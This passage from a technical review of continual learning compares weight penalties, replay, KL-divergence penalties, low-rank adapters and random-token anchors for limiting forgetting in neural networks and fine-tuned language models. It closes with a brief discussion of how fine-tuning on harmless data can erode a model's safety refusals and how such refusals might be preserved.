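Privacy is the best reason to use a penalty. Farquhar and Gal describe a hospital that trains a diagnostic model on its own patients and passes it to a second hospital to train further. If the first hospital may not share its records, the second can't use even a small replay buffer of them, but the old weights and Fisher values can be sent with the model. But these values are also computed from patient data and may reveal something about it. Farquhar and Gal therefore recommend tracking differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect the result.

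Storage is a weaker reason than it appears. The next table gives approximate storage for the Split MNIST network, at four bytes per number and one byte per pixel, not counting the network in use.

| Method | What it keeps | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| EWC, single penalty | Old weights and Fisher values | 3.8 MB |
| EWC, one penalty per task | The same for each of four past tasks | 15 MB |
| Learning without forgetting | Old network | 1.9 MB |
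| Replay or A-GEM | 100 images for each of ten classes | 0.8 MB |
| Embedding regularisation | The same images and their activations | 2.4 MB |
| Orthogonal gradient descent | 100 gradients | 191 MB |
| Context-dependent gating | List of inactive units for each task | Under 1 kB |

On Split CIFAR-100, the replay buffer takes 31 MB and a single EWC penalty about 50 MB. The comparison favours the penalty when the network is small, the examples are large or the number of classes keeps growing. *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* found that simple replay with the same extra storage did much better than online EWC and synaptic intelligence, especially on new classes.

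Pfülb and Gepperth also require that the time to learn a new task not depend on the number of earlier tasks, which they say more or less rules out replay. That is true of methods that replay all the old data. But van de Ven and colleagues tested a version that used as many old images as new ones in each step, which roughly doubled the work per step but did not slow down as tasks accumulated.

A penalty can also be combined with replay. Farquhar and Gal added 40 stored images per task to variational continual learning. On Split MNIST with a single output layer, the stored images seemed to account for the whole improvement. On permuted MNIST, the stored images did badly on their own, and the penalty did well with or without them. Only the combination worked in both cases. Adding a penalty can also improve on replay alone, as the rank-1 penalty did in Wang and colleagues' image generators.

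## Forgetting in large language models and what reduces it

People who fine-tune a large language model rarely have its pretraining data, but the model can generate similar text. This makes replay without stored examples much easier for text than it was for photographs.

### What fine-tuning damages

The source task of a language model is everything it learned before fine-tuning, and no single score measures all of it. The most direct measure is the loss on held-out pretraining text. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) expresses a rise in this loss as a multiplier on the number of training tokens. A multiplier of 90% means that the fine-tuned model predicts pretraining text only as well as a model trained on 10% fewer tokens.

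Researchers measure the forgetting of skills by comparing benchmark scores before and after fine-tuning. GSM8K tests school mathematics with 1,319 word problems, HumanEval runs the model's code for 164 programming tasks, and MMLU consists of exam questions on many subjects. Tests of single facts have the model complete sentences with a missing name or place. Tests of instruction following check whether answers obey explicit constraints, such as a word limit. Tests of safety training count how many harmful requests the model refuses.

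An average over benchmarks can hide a large loss on one of them. In *CFA*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL, a model that takes both images and text, on one new task at a time. After the 2-billion-parameter version learned to plan routes on a grid, its average score on ten other benchmarks rose by 0.4%, but its accuracy at counting objects in photographs fell by 40.5%. In the average, improvements in mathematics offset this loss.

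In another run, training on medical questions cut counting accuracy from 82.5% to 26.9%. The model still wrote fluent, orderly reasoning, but when asked to count waterlilies, it listed the three in the picture and then a fourth that was not there.

Kumar and colleagues therefore report the worst relative change among the ten benchmarks. This makes small losses look larger than they are, because the lowest of ten noisy changes tends to be negative even if the model has forgotten nothing. On one benchmark, the standard error of the 2B model's score was 6% of the score, so a worst change of −5% may be noise, but −40% is too large to be explained that way.

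### Why EWC is hard to apply

When the pretraining data is unavailable, EWC's Fisher values have to be estimated from substitute text, so EWC does not protect skills that the substitute text does not exercise. RecAdam avoids this problem because it penalizes changes to all weights equally.

Storage is also a problem. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the Fisher values take up 32 gigabytes at four bytes each, and the old weights add another 16 at two bytes each.

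The penalty also assumes that pretraining ended at a minimum of the source loss. According to Marek and colleagues, the best use of a computing budget is to stop pretraining after 7 to 20 tokens per parameter, though some small models train on up to 60,000. A model that stops at 20 tokens per parameter could still lower its loss a lot by training longer, so the gradient term that EWC drops from the Taylor expansion is not zero.

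Even with perfect Fisher values, λ would have to be large. Marek and colleagues pretrained one model on 30 billion tokens and fine-tuned it on 10 million. With averaged losses, the penalty would need λ = 3,000 to match multitask training on all these tokens.

EWC weights its penalty by Fisher values, which are close to zero when a classifier is confident, so the penalty does little to protect what that classifier has learned. This weakness should matter less in language models than in image classifiers, because a language model is rarely certain of the next word and so has larger Fisher values. Facts that the model recalls with near certainty are an exception.

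### Direct tests of weight penalties

#### Retrieving skills for AI agents

In *When Synthetic Data Hurts*, Murtaza, Nie and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 0.6-billion-parameter model to find useful instructions, called skills, in a collection of 34,396. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix W and trains a small correction BA, where B and A are thin matrices. The number of columns in B, called the rank, limits how complex the correction can be.

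Most of the training data were synthetic. The table shows the share of correct skills among the model's first ten results on new synthetic tasks and on two small sets of real ones.

| | 21 real tasks | 2,414 synthetic tasks | 10 real terminal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.549 | 0.534 | 0.850 |
| LoRA, rank 16, no penalty | 0.507 | 0.577 | 0.650 |
| Uniform penalty | 0.540 | 0.608 | 0.850 |
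| EWC | 0.540 | 0.607 | 0.850 |
| Distillation | 0.540 | 0.608 | 0.850 |
| Embedding anchor | 0.540 | 0.608 | 0.850 |

The embedding anchor penalises changes in the vectors that the model computes for skills. Murtaza and colleagues conclude that all four methods prevent forgetting, but the runs with a penalty also used a lower rank, a quarter of the learning rate and adapters only in the attention layers. When they kept these settings but set the embedding anchor's strength to zero, the three scores averaged 0.539, 0.609 and 0.850 over three seeds, so the settings account for the whole improvement.

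The paper does not report λ for EWC. Its formula also divides the penalty by the number of trainable weights, probably in the millions, so the penalty may have been too weak to have any effect. The experiment provides little evidence about whether EWC would help in a run where the model does forget.

#### Eight tasks in sequence

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning*, trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on eight tasks with 1,000 examples each, including finance, summarising meetings and completing code. They applied EWC to all the weights, with λ fixed at 0.5. The table gives results for Llama3-8B in one of three task orders.

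| | GSM8K | HumanEval | Average on the eight tasks | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 2.9 | 0 | 39.2 | −10.7 |
| EWC | 3.3 | 0 | 33.0 | −10.1 |
| Replay of earlier tasks | 3.1 | 0 | 45.5 | −2.0 |
| LoRA | 44.2 | 28.1 | 46.0 | −4.4 |
| Selected singular vectors | 51.6 | 30.5 | 49.6 | −0.9 |

Across all 12 combinations of model and task order, EWC stayed within three points of plain fine-tuning on GSM8K. This is expected because the experiment treats pretraining as inaccessible and EWC protects only the tasks in the sequence. The model had already trained on a whole task without protection before EWC had its first Fisher values. Replay likewise protected earlier tasks in the sequence, whose examples its buffer held, but not the school mathematics that GSM8K tests.

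The study used λ = 0.5. Its penalty lacks the usual factor of ½, so this corresponds to λ = 1 in the usual form, the natural value for two tasks of equal size with averaged losses. But the study reports no search over λ, and tuned values on MNIST were often in the hundreds or thousands. EWC beat plain fine-tuning on the eight tasks in 8 of the 12 combinations, by 2.4 points on average over all 12.

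#### Reinforcement learning with EWC

Kumar and colleagues tested more fairly whether EWC protects pretrained skills. They computed Fisher values before training, using images and questions from public datasets. They then trained Qwen3-VL with GSPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to each question and makes the better ones more likely. The table shows how scores changed from the original model with and without EWC, as percentages calculated from the published scores.

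| New task | Model size | Worst change: no penalty | Worst change: EWC | New-task accuracy: no penalty | New-task accuracy: EWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route planning | 2B | −27.9 | −17.0 | 78.7 | 51.1 |
| Route planning | 4B | −3.4 | −0.7 | 92.3 | 93.6 |
| Route planning | 8B | −22.6 | −17.1 | 96.0 | 93.6 |
| Medical questions | 2B | −49.9 | −0.2 | 99.0 | 84.5 |
| Medical questions | 4B | −36.0 | −94.1 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
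| Medical questions | 8B | −53.2 | −10.8 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Visual puzzles | 2B | −39.8 | −25.8 | 87.0 | 88.2 |
| Visual puzzles | 4B | −38.9 | −66.6 | 90.8 | 91.0 |
| Visual puzzles | 8B | −38.9 | −31.5 | 95.0 | 94.5 |

Kumar and colleagues stress the collapse in the 4B model, whose accuracy on questions about scanned documents fell from 64.4% to 3.8%. But EWC, though unreliable, reduced the worst performance loss in seven of the nine cases, and in five of those it lowered the new task's score by at most 2.4 points. In the medical run with 8B parameters, it cut the worst loss from 53% to 11%.

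The experiments tried penalty strengths λ of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.4 and kept the run with the highest accuracy on the new task. This rule can be used when the old data is missing, but it tends to favour a penalty too weak to restrict learning. A larger λ might have prevented some of the forgetting. Each entry comes from a single run, so chance also affects the results.

The collapse on documents is odd because the same model answered simple questions about charts as well as before (70.7% against 69.8%), so it could evidently still read text in images. One possible cause is a change in how it phrased or formatted its answers.

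Kumar and colleagues attribute EWC's failures to outdated curvature. They calculate a radius within which the quadratic approximation is guaranteed to be accurate, and the weights moved outside it after about 120 of 600 training steps. But the approximation can still be accurate beyond that radius. In the 2B model, a quadratic approximation of their own penalty stayed within 3% to 7% of the penalty's exact value for the whole run. Errors in the diagonal Fisher values, or a λ that was too small, may explain more of EWC's failures than the distance the weights moved.

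Averaging the old and new weights after training requires no curvature information. For route planning in the 2B model, an average with 60% weight on the fine-tuned model reduced the worst loss from 28% to 10%, while accuracy on the new task fell from 78.7% to 71.5%. All these averages lie on the straight line between the two solutions, as the uniform penalty's solutions did in the two-parameter example.

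### The argument that penalties cannot retain facts

Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* that weight penalties change how fast a model converges during continued pretraining, but not where it ends up. If they are right, the penalties slow the loss of old facts but don't prevent it.

Their theory uses a language model with one layer. A fact consists of a subject, a relation and an answer, as in "John's major was Math". The model gives each word s an attention weight a_s, and a table entry y_{o,s} records how strongly that word supports the answer o. The total score for an answer is Σ a_s y_{o,s}. Training moves the table towards

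y_{o,s} = (1/a_s)[ln Pr(s|o) + (1/L) ln Pr(o)]

where Pr(s|o) is how often word s occurs with answer o in the training text, Pr(o) is how often o is the answer, and L is the number of words. Summing over the words gives the logarithm of Pr(o) times all the Pr(s|o), so the model ends up predicting answers from word frequencies.

This explains why continued training erases facts. If the new text mentions other people called John, the entries for "John" move towards the frequencies in that text. Replaying old text changes the frequencies in the training data, and therefore the values that the entries move towards. Even a small share of replayed text greatly reduced forgetting in the analysis.

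The claim about penalties cannot be exactly right for EWC with a fixed anchor. The loss in this theory is convex in the table entries. If a protected entry has moved, the penalty's gradient, λF(θ − θ*_A), is not zero at a point where the loss's gradient is zero, so training cannot converge there. In the two-parameter example, the penalty moved the end point for x from 1 to 0.091.

The claim is nearly right when the Fisher values are tiny. Suppose the new loss for one parameter is ½(x − 1)² and the anchor is at 0. With λ = 1 and a Fisher value of 0.001, training ends at x = 0.999, close to the 1 it would reach with no penalty. A fact that the model knows with near certainty can have a Fisher value this small, so EWC may fail to retain it. The claim would also hold if the penalty's anchor followed the weights during training, because the penalty would then only slow them down.

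The other assumptions limit how far the theory applies to real models. It assumes that attention stays fixed while the table changes, that each answer is a single token, and that training uses plain stochastic gradient descent. Most language models are trained with Adam, which the study of output embeddings found can greatly enlarge the steps of weights with small gradients. Wang and colleagues report that models with many layers, trained on biographies of invented people, behave as the theory predicts, but a penalty that was merely too weak would produce the same behaviour.

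### Penalising changes in the outputs

A language model's outputs can be held in place more directly with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For an input x, the penalty is

KL = Σ_y p_old(y|x) log[p_old(y|x) / p_θ(y|x)]

where p_old gives the old model's predictions and p_θ the current ones. It is zero if the two agree and positive otherwise.

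The KL divergence and its gradient are zero at the source solution, and its second derivative, averaged over inputs, is the Fisher matrix F. The average penalty for a small weight change Δ is therefore approximately ½ΔᵀFΔ. EWC replaces the KL penalty with this approximation and keeps only the diagonal of F.

Using the exact KL divergence avoids both errors. In the earlier logistic example with p = 0.999, the loss rises by 0.69. The KL divergence for that weight change is also 0.69, while the quadratic penalty gives only 0.024. However, training with the exact divergence requires inputs on which to compare the models, and either the old model or its saved predictions.

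Like the quadratic penalty, the KL penalty resists improvements, because it treats the old model's mistakes as targets. It directly constrains the model only on the inputs used to compute it. In reinforcement learning, these are often questions from the new task. Kumar and colleagues tested this version with GRPO, a close relative of GSPO, and the 2B model still lost 33% on its worst benchmark after learning route planning and 36% after medical questions.

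Marek and colleagues instead computed the KL penalty on general text. They pretrained a model with 205 million parameters, then fine-tuned it on mathematics with 10 times the penalty added to the new loss. The model learned the mathematics with very little forgetting. Text generated by the old model worked as well for computing the penalty as real pretraining data.

#### Replay without stored text

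A language model can produce its own replay data because it learns to predict whole texts. Marek and colleagues sample from the old model before fine-tuning begins. They can then train on the samples with the ordinary next-token loss. If x is a text drawn from the old model, the expected loss is

E[−log p_θ(x)] = KL(p_old ‖ p_θ) + constant

so the average gradient is the same as for the KL penalty. The KL version retained slightly more, probably because it compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens, while the ordinary loss uses only the one token that the old model happened to choose.

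In a small test, a model with 2 million parameters learned to add numbers, reverse digits, sort digits and add modulo 1,000, one after another. Training on each new task erased its ability to do the earlier ones, but replaying examples the model had generated itself prevented all of this forgetting.

Models trained to follow instructions are harder to sample from because they mostly learn to write answers, not users' questions. When Marek and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the beginning-of-text token, it produced text like its pretraining data, such as the start of a medical article, a fairy tale or a Python program.

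They then fine-tuned this model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Applying the KL penalty to the model's own text almost eliminated the drop in accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge. The penalty worked equally well on the public pretraining data of another model, OLMo 3. But training on the OLMo 3 text with the ordinary loss caused more forgetting than using no replay, because the ordinary loss trains the model to imitate unfamiliar text, while the KL penalty trains it to keep predicting the text as it did before fine-tuning.

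#### When the model is full

Replay cannot help if the network lacks the capacity for both tasks. A language model stores roughly 2 to 4 bits of information per parameter, so one with 6 million parameters holds at most about 3 megabytes. Marek and colleagues pretrained two models of this size mainly on English and fine-tuned them on Spanish with the KL penalty. The model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The other was pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter, and it got worse at English whenever it improved at Spanish.

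Multitask training faces the same limit. When small models were trained to convergence on different mixtures of the two languages, none reached a low loss on both. The limit also appeared with a strong KL penalty, when small or heavily trained models failed to reach the target loss on Spanish even after 100 passes through the data.

Among models with the same pretraining loss, larger ones forgot less, with or without replay. In the image networks studied by Ramasesh and colleagues, by contrast, extra width had little effect on forgetting. The difference may be that language models trained on billions of tokens are closer to capacity. Replay reduced forgetting much more than increasing model size did.

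Lower learning rates also reduced forgetting, as in the experiments by Rofin and colleagues, but once the rate is low, halving it again doubles the number of steps and brings almost no further benefit. With replay, Marek and colleagues could use a high rate and finish much sooner without the extra forgetting.

### Low-rank adapters

The evidence on whether LoRA prevents forgetting looks contradictory. After the sequence of eight tasks, Llama3-8B scored 44.2 on GSM8K with LoRA and 2.9 without it. But when Marek and colleagues fine-tuned their 205-million-parameter model on mathematics, it learned less and forgot more with LoRA than with full fine-tuning.

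The difference may come from how much of the model changed. For Llama3-8B, the adapters had rank 8 and covered only two of the matrices in each attention layer. PiSSA, a variant of LoRA that starts from the strongest components of each weight matrix, scored 39.4 on GSM8K when it covered the same matrices, but 3.6 when Wang and colleagues extended it to all the linear layers. A variant that starts from the weakest components fell only from 45.5 to 41.6.

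Higher ranks also cause more forgetting. In the skill retrieval tests without a penalty, raising the rank from 8 to 32 while keeping the learning rate and layers fixed lowered the score on the 21 real tasks from 0.539 to 0.515. Adding the embedding anchor at rank 32 did not help, giving a score of 0.501. A low rank reduces forgetting only if changes in the few directions it allows do not hurt performance on the source task.

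The singular-vector method in the table for Llama3-8B tries to find such directions. Any weight matrix is a sum of simple pieces σuvᵀ, in which v picks out a pattern in the layer's input, u is the direction of the output and σ is the strength. The method trains all the strengths but changes u and v only in selected pieces. It estimates the harm of a change ΔW by how much it would alter the layer's output on old inputs:

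E‖ΔWx‖² = trace(ΔW Σ ΔWᵀ)

Here Σ is the average of xxᵀ over 30,000 public texts and programs. The quadratic estimate is the earlier Kronecker penalty with its gradient factor G replaced by the identity matrix, so it treats all of the layer's outputs as equally important. The method uses this estimate to choose what to train, rather than adding it to the loss.

Wang and colleagues tested the estimate by training equal numbers of pieces with low, medium or high predicted harm. GSM8K scores after all eight tasks were 51.4, 44.1 and 2.7, respectively. The quadratic estimate therefore helps predict forgetting even in a model with 8 billion parameters. Choosing only the pieces with the lowest predicted harm scored 51.1 on the eight tasks, about as well as the full method, which adds two more selection steps and scored 49.6.

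### Supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate given answers. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model generates its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. Several studies have found that models forget less with reinforcement fine-tuning when both methods reach similar accuracy on the new task.

Kumar and colleagues summarise three proposed reasons why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues, in *RL's Razor* (2026), argue that reinforcement learning on a model's own answers keeps it close to the original in KL divergence. Lai and colleagues (2025) attribute the effect to the variance of the reward, which acts as hidden regularisation. Chen and colleagues, in *Retaining by Doing* (2026), point to the training data and what each method optimises. Supervised fine-tuning has to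 cover all the answers in its data set, while reinforcement learning can concentrate on good answers the model already gives.

These effects could arise because supervised training and reinforcement learning have different gradients. Suppose the model gives the correct answer to a question with probability p. Supervised training raises log p, whose gradient is ∇p/p. Simple reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for the correct answer raises p, whose gradient is ∇p. At p = 0.01, the supervised gradient is 100 times as large. Supervised training therefore pushes the model hardest towards answers it is unlikely to give, which may require the largest changes to its weights.

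GRPO and GSPO also compare the answers sampled for each question with one another. If all the answers earn the same reward, because the question is too easy or too hard, that question doesn't change the weights.

Answering medical questions was the only one of the three new tasks that Qwen3-VL learned well from supervised examples at every model size. Supervised training reached 95% to 100% accuracy, but the worst-affected ability fell by 79% in the 2B model, 72% in the 4B model and 100% in the 8B model. GSPO reached at least 99% accuracy, and the corresponding drops were 50%, 36% and 53%. GSPO caused less forgetting at every size, but its losses were still severe.

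Following a critique by Luo and colleagues (2026), Kumar and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found little forgetting because pretraining had already covered much of their test material, so reinforcement learning mostly sharpened existing skills. But in Kumar and colleagues' own data, the correlation between the original model's skill at the new task and later retention was only 0.4 across nine combinations of model and task, too weak to confirm this. The type of model also matters, as they found far less forgetting from reinforcement learning in four small text-only models than in Qwen3-VL.

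### Anchors made of random tokens

To protect skills outside the new task, Kumar and colleagues also compare the current and old models on random sequences of tokens. They draw 1,280 sequences of 2,048 tokens before training starts, and the old model reads each one once. At each position, the program saves the average embedding of the predicted next token:

μ_old = (1/√d) Σ_v p_old(v) e_v

where e_v is the embedding of token v and d is its length. During training, the penalty is the squared distance between this saved vector and the current model's version of it. Tokens with similar embeddings can replace one another at little cost. Positions where the old model hesitated between a few candidates count for more.

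With this penalty, called content-free anchoring, the worst change was between −0.1% and −9.1% in all nine combinations of task and model size. Every model also learned the new task, with accuracies of 87% to 100%. Training steps took 11% longer. With the KL penalty on questions from the new task, they took 37% longer because that penalty has to run the old model at every step. The saved vectors for an 8B model take up about 22 gigabytes of ordinary memory.

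Random tokens worked better than real examples as anchors, though real examples worked better when there were only 320 anchors. In the 2B route-planning run, the worst loss was 3.5% with random tokens and 14% with 1,280 curated images and questions. Real examples contain fewer usable tokens, but random anchors still did better when both kinds had about 1.3 million.

As with French and Chater's random inputs, the old model's responses carry the information, and the inputs only have to draw it out. Kumar and colleagues express this as a ratio of curvatures. For a skill with curvature matrix H_s and anchors with curvature matrix H_r, let

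κ = max ΔᵀH_sΔ / ΔᵀH_rΔ

over the directions Δ in which training moves the weights. Near the old weights, the damage to the skill is at most κ times the damage measured on the anchors. In the two-parameter example, anchors with a curvature of 1 in both directions would give κ = 10, the curvature of L_A along x, whereas anchors that did not respond to x at all would give no protection along x. Curated examples can miss the directions that matter for a skill nobody thought to include, while random tokens respond at least a little in most directions.

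The embedding distance is not essential. With a KL penalty on the same random tokens and the same weighting of positions, the worst change was −5.8% on route planning. Accuracy on the new task was 91.9%, compared with 87.0% using the embedding distance. Without the weighting, the KL penalty's worst change was −14.5%.

Random text never passes through the part of the model that processes images, so using it as an anchor cannot reveal changes there. It also cannot resolve conflicts where the new task needs the same weights to behave differently. In those cases, Kumar and colleagues recommend using examples of the skill at risk of being forgotten. Most of their results come from single runs, although three runs per method on one task gave the same ranking of methods.

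### Safety training

Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken the effects of safety training. Marek and colleagues list safety and alignment behaviour among the things forgetting can affect. The mechanism can be the same as in other forgetting. If the new examples never call for a refusal, the fine-tuning loss does not rise when the model stops refusing harmful requests.

The experiments on penalties and replay described here measured skills and knowledge, not refusals, so they don't show how much safety training each method preserves. A good average on general benchmarks is weak evidence that safety training survived, because counting ability could collapse while the average rose.

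Replaying pretraining text is unlikely to preserve a model's refusals of harmful requests, because the model learns them mostly after pretraining and the text contains no examples of them. A KL penalty towards the safety-trained model is more promising if its inputs include requests that the model should refuse. The penalty would then compare the old and new models' responses to those requests, and it would not require the original safety data.

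Any method that keeps a model close to its old behaviour also keeps the faults in that behaviour. Kumar and colleagues say that their penalty does not check or improve the safety of the original model.
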